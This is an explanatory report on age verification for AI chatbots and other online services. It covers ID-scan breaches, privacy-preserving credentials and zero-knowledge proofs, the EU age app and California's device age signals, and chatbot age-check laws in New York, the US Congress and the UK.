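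Adults on ChatGPT can either accept profiling or end it by proving their age once, but both options are less private than typing in a birth date.

### What has leaked

In October 2025, Discord announced that hackers had broken into an outside company that handled its customer support. About 70,000 users may have had photographs of their government IDs exposed, according to Discord's statement, as reported by PC Gamer. The stolen data also included names, usernames, email addresses and IP addresses. People go by nicknames on Discord, and a thief with all of this data could work out who some of them are.

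The size of the Discord leak is disputed. Cyber Daily quoted vx-underground, a malware researcher, who counted 2,185,151 photographs related to age checks, about thirty times the number of users Discord said were affected. Discord called the larger figures wrong and said they were part of an attempt to extort money. Users might have sent several pictures each, but that can't explain so large a gap, and no outside count has settled the dispute.

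The support company had the photographs because it used them to review appeals over age decisions, so the victims were largely people who had made such appeals. Some of them were presumably old enough all along. A false block can therefore harm someone twice, first by shutting them out and then by leading them to submit a photo of their passport that could leak. AI companies have support queues for such appeals too, and adults whom Character.AI wrongly marked as minors have encountered them.

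A much larger leak came in 2026 from IDScan, a Louisiana company whose scanners read licences at marijuana dispensaries, car-hire desks and entertainment venues. On 1 September, Krebs on Security (2026) reported that a dark-web service called Nexus was selling scans of more than 153 million driving licences from the United States and Canada. Brian Krebs, who runs Krebs on Security, found his own licence among them, along with those of nine friends and relatives, who had all been travelling on or near the date stamped on the scan. Several had rented cars from Hertz. Zach Edwards, a security researcher, had shown his licence at an airport, a hotel and a dispensary on the day of his scan, but was sure only that the dispensary had scanned it.

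Some of the 153 million stolen scans came from age checks at a shop door, but many did not, so the total is not a count of people who proved their age. It may not be a count of distinct people either. Whittaker (2026), in *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*, reported that IDScan gave Illinois's attorney general preliminary estimates of 13 to 15 million people. Gonzales (2026), in *IDScan Breach Filing*, cited a filing that listed 13 million. A dispensary's regular customers may appear once for every visit, but the average person would have to appear about 11 times for both the scan total and the estimates of people to be right. IDScan hasn't explained how it reached its estimate.

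The dates show what retention did. IDScan says the intruders had access from April to September 2026. Krebs's licence was scanned in June 2025. If the company is right about when the break-in began, the thieves took a picture that had been sitting in its cloud for ten months after the rental desk had any use for it. (The thieves themselves claimed to have been copying data for over a year.)

Leaked scans can do lasting damage. Criminals use licences to open credit accounts, and people hiding from a violent partner can't change their faces. Krebs's record also included infrared and ultraviolet images, which show security features that document readers look for. Experts told him that a stolen set could serve as a template for forgeries good enough to pass an automated check, so a leak from one age check could make the next one easier to fool.

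IDScan responded to the breach by offering free credit monitoring and identity protection. The company also said in its notice that full access to the data had "required payment", which Smalley (2026), in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans*, read as playing down the incident. IDScan had instructed search engines not to list the page with the notice.

Techdirt's *Hackers Expose The Massive Surveillance Stack Hiding Inside Your “Age Verification” Check* (2026) argues that compulsory age checks create stores of biometric data that hackers will breach "every single time". Techdirt's *Yet Another ID Verification Service Breached* (2024) made a similar case about a firm that checked identities for Uber and TikTok. "Every single time" is too strong, because a firm that erases each picture at once has none for hackers to steal. But the Discord and IDScan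 cases show that a document can end up somewhere its owner never thought of, such as a contractor's support system or a scanner company's cloud.

### Who has to delete

IDScan's customers could have avoided some of this by paying more. *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms* (Krebs, 2026) quotes the company's documentation, which says new customers' records all stay in the cloud by default. Customers on the Basic plan can't change that setting, while those on more expensive plans can have scans erased periodically or store nothing. A shop on the Basic plan therefore keeps customers' records even if it only needs to know whether they are 21.

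Companies that sell ID scanners commonly store scans by default. The Industry Group, which tracks these companies, reviewed 26 vendors' policies in September 2026 and found that ten published nothing about how long they keep images. Its analyst, Craig Allen Keefner, blames a habit of treating a scan as a record to file when the customer needs only a yes or no. The group expects vendors to start advertising that they keep nothing and charging for storage, which would also make the safest option the cheapest one.

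The official response to the IDScan breach has so far been mainly an FBI investigation and a letter. In November 2026, six members of Congress from both parties wrote to IDScan, Persona and three other identity firms, telling them to collect, share and store as little data as possible and asking for details of how they manage and protect it (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers warn ID verification companies to bolster security after September hack*). The letter doesn't accuse Persona of a leak, but it means that members of Congress are now questioning a firm that checks ages for two of the main AI companies.

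State laws offer limited privacy protection for ID checks, and Keefner called the mandate to scan "the mature part of the law." Illinois makes dispensaries scan every customer's ID and sets no limit on how long anyone may keep the image. Texas has a one-year deadline for destroying biometric identifiers such as face geometry, but it doesn't cover a photograph of a licence. Arizona forbids keeping the evidence after an age check, but only for adult websites.

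The clearest American precedent for a duty to delete personal data involves Drizly, an online marketplace where adults could order alcohol from local shops. In 2018 an employee posted the login details for Drizly's cloud account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and hackers used the company's servers to mine cryptocurrency. According to the FTC, Drizly did not fix the underlying problems. In 2020 a hacker got into an employee's account, found the company's GitHub login and stole personal information on about 2.5 million customers. Some of that information was later offered for sale on the dark web.

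Drizly held email and postal addresses, phone numbers, device identifiers, location data and information bought from other companies. The case shows how much more data an alcohol shop holds about its customers than an alcohol brand's website does. A site with only a date field would have held little that a thief could sell. The FTC's list includes no identity documents, so the case wasn't a leak of age-check records.

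The FTC's final order made Drizly destroy any personal data it didn't need to serve its customers, and publish a schedule explaining what it collects and why. It also requires the chief executive, James Cory Rellas, to set up a security programme at any other business he goes on to run that collects data on more than 25,000 people. The deletion rule would be easy to apply to age checks, since a service that has learned that a customer is over 21 rarely needs the picture of the licence again. But the order binds only Drizly and Rellas, and the FTC acted after the theft.

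### Adults who can't pass

Anyone can type a birth date, but not everyone has the ID that a stronger check may require. About 11 percent of American adults, nearly 30 million people, have no driving licence or similar photo ID, according to an estimate that Lueks and colleagues cite. Low-income and marginalised people are over-represented among them. Homeless people, migrants and foreign visitors may also lack the document that a service accepts, and a French citizen living in Germany may have an ID that a German scheme doesn't recognise. Other people have the right documents but lack a phone with a decent camera, or struggle with the on-screen steps.

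Selfie checks were meant to help these people, and they do help a 45-year-old without a licence. They help young adults least, because anyone who looks younger than the buffer age must show a document, and young adults are less likely to have one. An estimated 60 percent of Americans aged 15 to 19 have no photo ID of this kind. The 18- and 19-year-olds among them can fail the selfie check because they look their age, then fail the document check because they have no document.

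Because the software makes larger errors for some groups, such as East African women, adults in those groups are probably more likely to be asked for identity documents. British providers have been slow to address this. McConvey (2026) reports in *UK digital ID providers improve accessibility, but biometric alternatives lag* that the Office for Digital Identities and Attributes, the government body that oversees digital identity services, found gaps in providers' testing across demographic groups and in the alternatives they offer to biometric checks.

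Offering several methods shuts out fewer people, but Lueks and colleagues warn that it can create different classes of users. A German citizen might prove her age with a digital credential that reveals nothing else, while a visitor would have to give up more privacy by uploading a passport, and someone with neither would get no access.

The harm from exclusion depends on what a service does with people whose age it can't confirm. If a distillery's website turns an adult away, they can read about whisky elsewhere. A wrongly blocked adult loses far more on Claude, which closes the account, than on ChatGPT, which offers a teen version instead. An adults-only assistant therefore has more reason to offer several ways to appeal.

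### Anonymity

If a site doesn't require an account and stores nothing about its visitors, it has to check their age on every visit, which annoys them. Lueks and colleagues expect such sites to push people into opening accounts or accepting more persistent tracking, so that one check lasts. Adults who used to browse privately would then leave a record of their browsing, even if the age check itself revealed nothing about them.

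AI companies may face the same pressure. ChatGPT and Gemini still answer people who aren't signed in, and a guest's verified age can't last beyond the session unless it is stored on the device. Requiring everyone to sign in would solve this problem but end anonymous use. German law complicates a sign-in requirement because digital services must allow anonymous or pseudonymous use where feasible and reasonable.

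Once built, age-check systems could be put to other uses, since the tools that prove someone is over 18 could also prove nationality or residence status. Lueks and colleagues give no example of a system that has already been repurposed this way, so this remains a concern about what governments might do later. The risk that more subjects will become age-restricted is better documented. Lueks and colleagues cite schools and governments that have restricted material on reproductive health and gender identity in the name of protecting children.

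### What people say they will accept

More people support age checks than are willing to go through them. In a 2025 British poll, large majorities supported the checks in principle, but only 37 percent would show proof of age to use social media and 19 percent to use a dating app. In the United States, 71 percent of adults favoured making social media users verify their age, but in a separate survey two-thirds were uncomfortable with giving social media companies a government ID.

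The most detailed survey is the Social Research Centre's *Age Assurance Consumer Research* (2024), which the Australian government commissioned before its social media law took effect. It covered 3,140 adults and 807 children aged 8 to 17. About nine in ten adults supported age checks to some extent, and 56 percent were very supportive. The very supportive share was higher among women (62 percent) than men (50 percent), and rose from 47 percent of people aged 18 to 24 to 71 percent of those aged 75 or over. Selfie checks also burden the youngest adults, the least supportive group, the most.

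Only 4.4 percent fully trusted online platforms to store their personal information securely. Their comfort with each kind of evidence, as Lueks and colleagues report it, varied widely:

| Evidence | Adults comfortable sharing it to prove their age |
|---|---|
| Official ID card | About two-thirds |
| Face scan or voice print | About 38 percent |
| Credit card details | About 16 percent |
| Tracking of their online activity | About 16 percent |

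Lueks and colleagues also write that Australians preferred a face scan to an ID document, but these figures contradict that. Most AI companies start with inference, one of the two methods that Australians liked least. Most people would accept a document check, but that method has produced the large leaks. Many respondents may have known little about the methods, since only 18 percent of adults had heard of age-estimation systems.

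In the Australian survey, which covered services from pornography to online shopping, 48 percent of people were willing to use age checks for dating apps and 29 percent for shopping. People seem more willing to prove their age where they can see why it matters. If so, they might accept a check on a romantic AI companion more readily than on a homework assistant, although the companion's records are more sensitive. The British poll's figure of 19 percent for dating apps casts some doubt on this, but the two surveys asked different questions.

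Four in five Australian adults said that age checks would not put them off using a website, or would make them more likely to use it. Such answers may not predict what people do. In Britain, traffic to pornography sites fell sharply after age checks became compulsory in the summer of 2025. Some of the missing visitors were minors, and others had switched on software that hides their location, but many were probably adults who approved of the rule but didn't want to show their face or passport.

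## Can a service learn that a user is an adult without learning who they are?

A companion app needs to know only that a new user is over 18, but a passport scan reveals far more. Since the early 2000s, cryptographers have been designing ways to share only that one fact. The European Union is now building a phone app based on their work, while California has chosen a much simpler approach. How much a service learns depends largely on how it receives the result of an age check.

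### Three routes from the check to the service

In an online check, the service sends the user to a checking firm or a bank when she asks for access, and the firm or bank sends back the result. Signing in to a shop with a Google account works in a similar way. The firm or bank normally learns which service she wants to open, and Lueks and colleagues think this is close to impossible to avoid. They therefore advise against online checks, except where a service infers age from its own data and needs no outside firm.

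A phone or other device can establish its user's age once, store the result and send an age claim to any service that requests it. If the phone itself reads the passport or estimates age from a selfie, nobody else sees the passport or selfie. But the service can't tell a true claim from one faked by a modified phone.

With a credential, an outside issuer checks the user's age once and gives her phone a signed statement, which the phone later uses to prove that she is old enough. A modified phone can't forge the statement, because only the issuer can sign it.

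| | Online check | Device claim | Credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could learn which services she uses | The checking firm | Nobody new | Nobody new, if the design is good |
| Whether the service can confirm that a check took place | Yes | No | Yes |
| How long one adult's help lasts a minor | One visit, unless the service stores the result | As long as the device keeps the result | Until the credential expires |

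The online check does best in the last row. If the service stores nothing, a 15-year-old needs an adult's help on every visit. The other two routes lack this protection, and stronger cryptography can't add it, because the mathematics works the same way whoever is holding the phone.

### How a credential works

The European Commission's *Threat Model*, a list of the ways its age app could fail, describes a typical credential. For a 34-year-old who wants to use a companion app, the steps are:

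1. She installs the age app and proves her age to an issuer, either with her national electronic ID or by scanning her passport's chip and taking a selfie.
2. The issuer signs a short statement that the holder is over 18, leaving out her name and birth date, and sends it to her phone.
3. The phone stores the statement, and the issuer can delete the passport data.
4. Weeks later, the companion app asks for proof of age and sends a random number with the request.
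5. She approves with a PIN or fingerprint, and her phone sends a proof tied to that random number, so nobody who copies the proof can use it again.
6. The companion app checks the issuer's signature and lets her in.

The issuer makes a digital signature with a secret key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to test the signature. The test fails if even one character of the statement has changed. The European Commission publishes a list of approved issuers' public keys, and services can keep a copy. The companion app therefore contacts nobody in step 6, and the issuer doesn't learn that she used her proof, just as a licensing office doesn't learn when a driver shows a licence in a bar.

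### Signatures as serial numbers

A signature is a long string of characters that is, in practice, unique. If a user's phone showed the same one to a companion app and a dating site, the two companies could compare records and see that they had the same customer. To address this, the issuer in the EU design signs about 30 separate proofs at a time, each valid for at most three months, and the phone deletes each proof after showing it once.

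An assistant that requires proof only when she opens an account would use one of the 30 proofs. A website without accounts that required proof on every visit would use all 30 in a month if she visited daily. She would then have to go back to the issuer, or the app would have to reuse proofs, which would make her recognisable again.

Single-use proofs don't protect her from an issuer that keeps records. If her issuer is a bank that numbers her proofs from 1 to 30 and keeps the list, and she uses number 7 at the companion app, the bank and the app could link that number to her name by comparing records. The European Commission directs issuers not to keep such lists, but she can't know whether hers complies. Lueks and colleagues therefore consider batches of single-use proofs less private than zero-knowledge proofs.

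### A zero-knowledge proof with two balls

A zero-knowledge proof lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, Anna has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. Ben is colour-blind and doubts that they differ. He holds them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks Anna whether he swapped them.

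Anna can answer correctly every time by looking at the colours. If both balls were the same colour, she could only guess and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben can be confident that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

In an age check, the phone plays Anna's part and the service plays Ben's. The phone proves to the service that it holds a statement, signed by an approved issuer, that the user is over 18, without showing the statement or the signature. It does this in a single message instead of rounds of questions. Two services that compare their messages find nothing that matches, and the bank's list can't be used to identify the user because number 7 never leaves the phone.

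A proof of age hides only the information that the age check would otherwise reveal. A companion app still has the user's email address, her payment card if she subscribes, and whatever she tells it.

### The European app

On 29 April 2026 the European Commission issued a non-binding recommendation that every member state offer at least one compliant age-verification app by 31 December, according to Inside Privacy. Countries can launch the app by itself or build it into the digital identity wallet that EU law requires them to offer by the same date. Biometric Update reported growing doubt that most would have the wallet ready. In November, the Commission's *EU Age Verification Blueprint* listed seven countries piloting the app (France, Denmark, Greece, Italy, Spain, Cyprus and Ireland) and linked to testing instructions for the French and Danish versions.

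The app's privacy protections improved during the year. In March, Lueks and colleagues criticised the pilot version because it didn't guarantee that services couldn't link a user's visits. In April, Bednar (2026) complained in *EU Age Control* that the sample app's cryptography didn't match the marketing. The European Commission's *EU Age Verification Blueprint* made zero-knowledge proofs the standard method in August, with single-use signed proofs as a fallback for phones that can't produce them. Services have to accept both. The fallback shows who issued the proof, which usually reveals the user's country, so people with older phones may get weaker privacy.

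The chosen scheme, Longfellow, came from Google, one of the two companies that control most phone software. In 2025 it proposed building age proofs directly from the signed data in modern passports and identity cards, without a separate age issuer. Lueks and colleagues warned that this approach was highly complex and that other cryptographers had yet to verify it. The European Commission points to three outside reviews in 2025 and a peer-reviewed paper in 2026. If someone finds a flaw, countries can switch to the fallback and keep the app running.

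According to EFF's *ZKP’s Aren’t Age Verification Silver Bullets*, real-world tests have already shown that zero-knowledge proofs don't deliver what supporters of age-check laws hoped for. The Age Verification Providers Association (AVPA), an industry group, replied that EFF was criticising bad uses of a sound technology, and that whether an issuer can track people depends on design and governance. AVPA is right about the technology, but its answer also supports EFF's worry, since ordinary users can't see which design choices a provider has made. Celi, Den Hartog and Haddadi argue in *The limits of zero-knowledge for age-verification* that credentials relying on central authorities can exclude people and give those authorities a new point of control, however good the proofs are.

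Age-checking companies can also avoid learning where their checks are used. Persona's *Double-Blind Verification* (2026) describes a system that lets the company bill for each check without being able to connect it to the service that requested it. If a client such as OpenAI uses this system, Persona's records shouldn't show that a particular person was trying to open a romantic chatbot.

The EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would extend age checks to AI services, among others, and rely on identity wallets in the long term (Burt, 2026, *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance*). The EU also plans to use its age-verification app to keep children under 13 off social media (CNA, 2026, *How the EU's age-verification app for children would work*). Proving that somebody is over 13 will be harder than proving that they are over 18, because many 13-year-olds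 have no identity document for an issuer to check.

### California's birth-date field

California's Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025 will require operating systems to provide age signals starting on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended the act in September 2026, and GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026) reproduces the final text. When somebody sets up a phone or computer, the operating system must ask for the birth date or age of the device's main user, which it uses to place that user in one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. An app must request the bracket when somebody downloads and opens it, but its developer never receives the birth date.

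California's law makes the "account holder" responsible for entering the user's age. The account holder is either an adult user or the parent or guardian of a user under 18. The maker of the operating system doesn't have to verify the answer, according to *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety*, a guide from the law firm Kelley Drye. A 15-year-old who sets up her own phone can enter a birth date in 2004, just as she could on a chatbot's website, and the phone will report her as an adult to every app that requests her age. Texas passed a stricter law, which Ma and colleagues describe as requiring app stores to verify ages and obtain a parent's consent.

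Having the operating system collect the birth date, instead of each app, still has advantages. A parent may enter the date before handing over the phone, when the child isn't yet trying to get into a particular app. The child then can't claim a different age in each new app. If the date is true, the operating system can also move the child into the next age bracket at 13, 16 and 18.

Under the California law, developers can also no longer stay unaware of their users' ages by not asking, as Reddit did in Australia. The law requires app developers to request the signal and treats them as having "actual knowledge" of a user's age bracket even if they ignore the answer.

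Some parents will enter a false age, as many have done on social media, and that age will then affect every app on the phone. A false adult date may protect a company better than one typed on its own website, because the law requires developers to rely mainly on the signal, and those that make a good-faith effort to comply aren't liable if it is wrong. The exception is when a developer has its own "clear and convincing" information that the user's age is different. The law's examples are ages that an account holder has given for family members. They don't include chat messages or the output of age-prediction software, so it is unclear whether a chatbot company must act when a user with an adult signal writes that she is 15. A plain statement like that seems more likely to qualify than a software prediction.

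The signal covers apps but not ordinary browsing. Earlier versions of the amendment, which CalMatters has archived, would have sent it to browsers and websites too. Legislators dropped that part, and EFF welcomed the change but still considers the underlying law unconstitutional. If a teenager uses an assistant's app, the company must apply her age bracket to the same account on its website, but it gets no signal if she only uses the website. Many older phones may not send a useful signal either. For devices set up before 2027, the operating system only has to offer a way to enter an age by July 2027, and owners can ignore it.

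Lueks and colleagues recommend device-based checks over credentials, arguing that determined minors can evade both but that device-based checks have fewer side effects. In their proposal, the phone reads an identity document or estimates the user's age from their face. California requires neither, so its age signal has the same privacy advantages but lacks that evidence of age.

### Lent phones and shared computers

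The EU app asks for a PIN or fingerprint before each proof, so a child who picks up a parent's unlocked phone can't use the app unless they know the PIN or their fingerprint is also on the phone. When somebody uses the phone to prove their age to a website on a computer, the standard method checks that the two devices are close together. This stops a stranger in another city from approving a teenager's request, but an older brother in the same room could still approve it.

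The brother could instead enroll on his sister's phone with his own identity. She would then hold about 30 proofs, which she could use without him for up to three months. If he enrolled with a passport, the app would compare his face with the passport photograph. Enrolling with an electronic ID involves no face comparison, so he could share his login details with her from anywhere. The European Commission wants issuers to limit how many batches of proofs one person can get. This should make it hard to sell proofs to hundreds of minors, but it would hardly affect a brother who gets his sister four batches a year.

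*Age Assurance v2.0* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes a stronger design that locks the credential with a key made from the holder's face or another physical feature. A live check recreates the key each time, so the sister couldn't open her brother's credential without him. The European Commission rejected continuous face scans as a disproportionate invasion of privacy. That judgement is reasonable for a website that checks age on every visit, but an assistant that checked once per account would need only one scan.

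A proof of age also applies only to the moment someone gives it. Most assistants would then record that the account belongs to an adult. If a parent proves her age and stays signed in on the family laptop, her 12-year-old gets the adult version without lying. California's signal describes only a device's main user, and the law imposes no liability when someone else uses a shared device. A library computer may have no main user.

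Lueks and colleagues think that only continuous age inference might detect that a different person has taken over an account. OpenAI, however, stops predicting a ChatGPT user's age once they have proved it. Continuing to predict it would catch some children on their parents' accounts, but it would also mean profiling adults who have already shown they are over 18.

### Issuers and phone makers

Every service that accepts a credential depends on the issuer. If criminals stole an issuer's secret key, they could produce genuine-looking proofs for anyone. The EU design has no standard way to cancel individual proofs, so forged ones could circulate for up to three months, according to the European Commission. The Commission accepts this risk because a proof can't be used to open a bank account, only to show that its holder is over an age limit. It advises services that protect something more valuable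 to add a way to cancel proofs.

A tampered phone can also send false results to an honest issuer. *If the European Age Verification app launches today, it will be broken*, a critique from the rival wallet project Yivi, pointed out that in an early version of the EU design the phone checked the passport itself and sent the issuer only the result. Since August, issuers have had to confirm that the app is a genuine copy of an approved one.

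Apple and Google offer the best-known tests of whether an app or phone is genuine. Bednar objects that relying on them lets two American companies decide which phones Europeans can use to prove their age. The European Commission describes those tests as only one example, so a country could use something else. Lueks and colleagues recommend device-based checks despite a similar drawback, warning that the checks would give Apple and Google more market power.

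California's signal law leaves some people outside both companies' systems. In March, Lueks and colleagues warned that it could apply to open-source operating systems such as Linux, which volunteers often maintain. The September amendment exempts anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets people copy and change it. A Linux user's computer may therefore send no age signal, and an AI company that wants to know her age has to find out some other way. The law doesn't stop the company from asking her to type her birth date.

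## What do laws now accept as an age check for AI products?

Recent laws still let a company ask for a birth date, but most of the newer rules require other evidence before the company can treat a user as an adult. If a user enters a date that makes her 15, the company generally has to treat her as 15. Several of the rules that require other evidence don't cover AI assistants, or cover only some of them.

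| Rule | Is a typed adult birth date enough? | Does the rule reach AI assistants? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's chatbot law | No | Yes, for 12 listed features | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| GUARD Act (US Senate bill) | No | Only AI companions | Awaiting a Senate vote |
| UK Online Safety Act | No | Only some, depending on how they work | In force, with wider coverage proposed |
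| EU guidelines on protecting minors | No | Only on online platforms | Non-binding |
| Australia's age-restricted material codes | No | Yes, if they can produce restricted material | In force |
| Brazil's child-protection statute | No | Probably | In force |
| US alcohol industry codes | Yes | No | Voluntary |

### New York's chatbot law

New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which Governor Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, covers any generative AI system that people talk to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini fit that description, as does Replika. The law exempts customer-service bots and tools for research or technical help, but only if they can't respond on other topics. A maths tutor that refused every other subject might qualify, but a general assistant can't. The law also exempts systems that a business uses internally.

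The law lists 12 "unsafe AI companion features". They include:

- suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has feelings
- implying a personal or professional relationship with the user
- offering the chatbot's "personal opinions", or flattering the user
- asking unprompted questions about the user's emotions
- using health or personal details from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours before
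- promoting suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse
- encouraging the user to keep secrets
- producing sexually explicit material

The Business Council of New York State's objections to an earlier draft still partly apply. An assistant can remember from one week to the next that a pupil struggles with fractions, because the memory limit covers only health and personal matters. But "I think you did a great job" could still count as a personal opinion or flattery. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told LaCasse that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

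A company may offer these features to somebody in New York only if it has used a permitted method to determine that the user is not a "covered minor". The law defines a covered minor as a person the company actually knows to be under 18. Without the required check, a company could protect itself by never finding out users' ages. The Business Council of New York State complained that the duty to check age contradicts the "actual knowledge" standard. The drafting is awkward, but the practical effect is clearer. According to *New York just banned AI chatbots from pretending to be human* (Gioino, 2026), companies can't offer the features to any user whose age they haven't confirmed.

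Until New York's rules on permitted methods take effect, a company may rely on self-declaration only "if the user self-declares minor status". If a New Yorker tells ChatGPT she is 15, OpenAI can put her in the teen version on her word alone, but if she says she is 22, the company must get better evidence or withhold the 12 features. The same applies to guests without an account.

During that period, companies must also offer more than one method. At least one must either work without government ID, as a selfie does, or keep the user anonymous to the company, as the EU app's proof of age does even when it is based on a passport.

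Companies must delete the information they collect for an age check immediately after the attempt, unless another state or federal rule requires them to keep it. A chatbot company that used IDScan's Basic plan, which keeps scans of licences indefinitely, would break this rule. New York's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, restitution for users, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The law doesn't define how to count violations. If a court counted each user separately, the penalty for 1,000 users could reach $25 million.

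### Error limits in New York

For permitted methods, the chatbot law refers to the SAFE for Kids Act, a 2024 state law that restricts personalised social media feeds for people under 18. The attorney general released the act's final rules in July 2026, and they take effect on 25 January 2027. Until then, for the chatbot law's first 24 days, its own fallback standard applies.

The duty to offer several methods appears only in the fallback standard, although press accounts describe it as permanent. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice* says the SAFE for Kids rules generally don't require a choice of methods, although a platform that checks government ID must offer an alternative. On a literal reading, the duty lapses on 25 January unless the attorney general writes it into separate chatbot rules.

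The SAFE for Kids rules allow age estimation, age verification and age inference, which ZwillGen's *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026) describes as using "verified information other than a direct statement of age". A typed adult birth date fits none of the three. An accredited outside tester must certify each method every year, and the rules cap the share of minors it may mistake for adults. Biometric Update's *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect* lists the caps:

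| Real age | Highest permitted false-pass rate |
|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 0.1% |
| 8 to 13 | 1% |
| 14 to 15 | 2% |
| 16 | 8% |
| 17 | 15% |

Typed birth dates would miss these targets even if the rules allowed them. In Ofcom's 2024 survey, 17 percent of British 8- to 12-year-olds with a social media profile had a recorded age of at least 18. New York's cap for that age group is 1 percent.

Some of the stronger checks would also have trouble meeting New York's caps. If a service had equal numbers of users at each age from 13 to 17, a method that exactly met the cap for each age would pass 5.6 percent of them as adults. The leaked rate for OpenAI's software is about 12 percent, more than twice that. Facial estimation does better with the oldest minors. With a buffer age of 25, Yoti's program passed 6.7 percent of 17-year-olds in the US government's tests, less than half of what New York permits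 for that age.

The rules don't cap how often checks wrongly block adults. Testers have to measure these errors and users can appeal, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute argues that companies will have an incentive to choose methods that turn away adults. For example, if Yoti raised its program's buffer age from 25 to 28, the share of adults sent for further proof would rise from 9.2 to 15.2 percent. Both settings meet the cap for 17-year-olds, and the rules don't reward the company for choosing the one that bothers fewer adults.

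The caps also leave out inconclusive results. If every method a company offers is inconclusive for a user and the company has no other knowledge that she is a minor, it may presume that she is an adult. As an invented example, suppose a service has 1,000 users aged 17, and its only method is inconclusive for 400 of them and wrongly passes 60 of the other 600. Its false-pass rate is 10 percent, within the cap, but it could treat 460 of the 1,000 as adults. Certification also covers the rate of inconclusive results and a "total accuracy minimum", according to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*, which may prevent such an extreme outcome.

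A method must also detect at least 98 percent of attempts to get around it. The Knight-Georgetown Institute objects that this percentage depends on which tricks the tester tries. A method would score higher if testers held printed photographs up to the camera than if children had their older brothers take the selfies.

The attorney general published praise from age-checking firms. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, notes that these firms will profit from the rules. That is a good reason to discount their praise, but it doesn't make the standards unworkable.

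### Other states and the bills in Congress

Twelve states had passed some form of chatbot safety law by July 2026, LaCasse reports. Many of the duties in these laws start when a company knows that a user is a minor. For example, California's first companion-chatbot law, in force since January 2026, requires extra reminders and limits on sexual content for users the operator knows are under 18. A 15-year-old who enters a 2004 birth date may therefore miss the protections that a truthful one would get.

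California's newer law avoids the difficulty by letting operators give everyone the protections meant for minors. It also requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children and undergo an independent audit, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). California's device age signals start on the same day as New York's chatbot law (Alajaji, *New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect*, 2026).

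The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) is the most developed federal bill on chatbot age checks. The version introduced in October 2025 would have made companies verify the age of everyone who used almost any AI chatbot, and it said that asking users to confirm their age or give a birth date "is not sufficient". The Judiciary Committee reported a narrower version on 11 May 2026 that would require age checks only for AI companions. Under that version, the age check must be a process that "does not solely require" such a confirmation or birth date, so a company could still collect a birth date alongside something stronger.

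Under the revised bill, acceptable evidence includes a verified identity document, a bank record based on one, or an age that an operating system or app store derived from one. A typed birth date passed on by a phone in California would not qualify on that basis. The bill also allows "any other commercially reasonable method", which could include a selfie check. EFF, which opposes the bill, says the bill's methods are still tied to people's real-world identities. That is true of the four methods the bill names, but not necessarily of this fifth category.

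The GUARD Act would bar minors from AI companions. When the law took effect, 180 days after enactment, companies would have to freeze every existing companion account until its user proved they were an adult. On an app as large as Character.AI, millions of adults might have to prove their age at once. Companies would also have to repeat the check periodically, and could not assume a user was an adult just because they shared an internet address or device with one. Each violation could cost up to $250,000.

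It is less clear which assistants count as companions. The definition requires a chatbot to simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction. It must also show persistent affection, engage with the user's "emotional disclosures", or present itself as a character or sentient being. Replika plainly fits. A court would have to decide whether ChatGPT fits when someone spends a month telling it about a divorce.

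The bill passed committee unanimously, according to the campaign page *AI Tech Can Leave Children Vulnerable*, and awaits a full Senate vote. The House also has a version. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 has to start again. The U.S. Senate's *CHAT Act* (2025), another bill on companion chatbots that hasn't become law, would likewise require accounts and freeze existing ones.

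### Britain's gap for one-to-one chatbots

*Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act* (2024, last updated September 2026), guidance from Ofcom, which enforces the Act, lists self-declaration among the methods "not capable of being highly effective". Ofcom also rejects debit cards, because minors can have them, and contract terms that forbid children to use a service. Methods it considers capable of meeting the standard include credit cards, photo ID matched to the user, facial age estimation, bank and mobile-operator records, digital identity services and age estimates based on an email address.

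Using one of these methods isn't enough, because Ofcom judges the whole process on technical accuracy, robustness in real use, reliability and fairness. Unlike New York, it sets no numerical standards. In the most serious cases it can fine a company £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

According to RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots*, the act covers a chatbot if it belongs to a service where users share content with each other, searches several websites or databases, or provides pornographic content. A chatbot that only talks one-to-one, doesn't search and can't generate pornography is outside the act.

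Under the UK's Online Safety Act, an assistant that returns live web results counts as a search service, but that doesn't oblige it to check ages. Ofcom's guidance applies that duty to services where users share content and to publishers of pornography. A tool that generates pornographic images needs highly effective age checks, according to Mondaq's *Chatbots and the UK's Online Safety Act*. But the act's duties for pornography publishers exclude content that consists only of text, so a companion app that conducts written erotic role play with a 15-year-old can fall outside the rules for sites with explicit photographs.

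The government intends to change this. In June 2026 Liz Kendall, then the responsible minister, wrote to Ofcom that the government would ban AI chatbots from offering sexually explicit content to under-18s. Her *June progress statement* (2026) gave no date for the ban. On 8 December the government opened a seven-week consultation on bringing standalone chatbots under the Online Safety Act. The aim is to let Ofcom enforce rules on illegal content, according to *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (The News International, 2026). Much of what worries parents about AI companions is legal, so this change alone might not require an age check.

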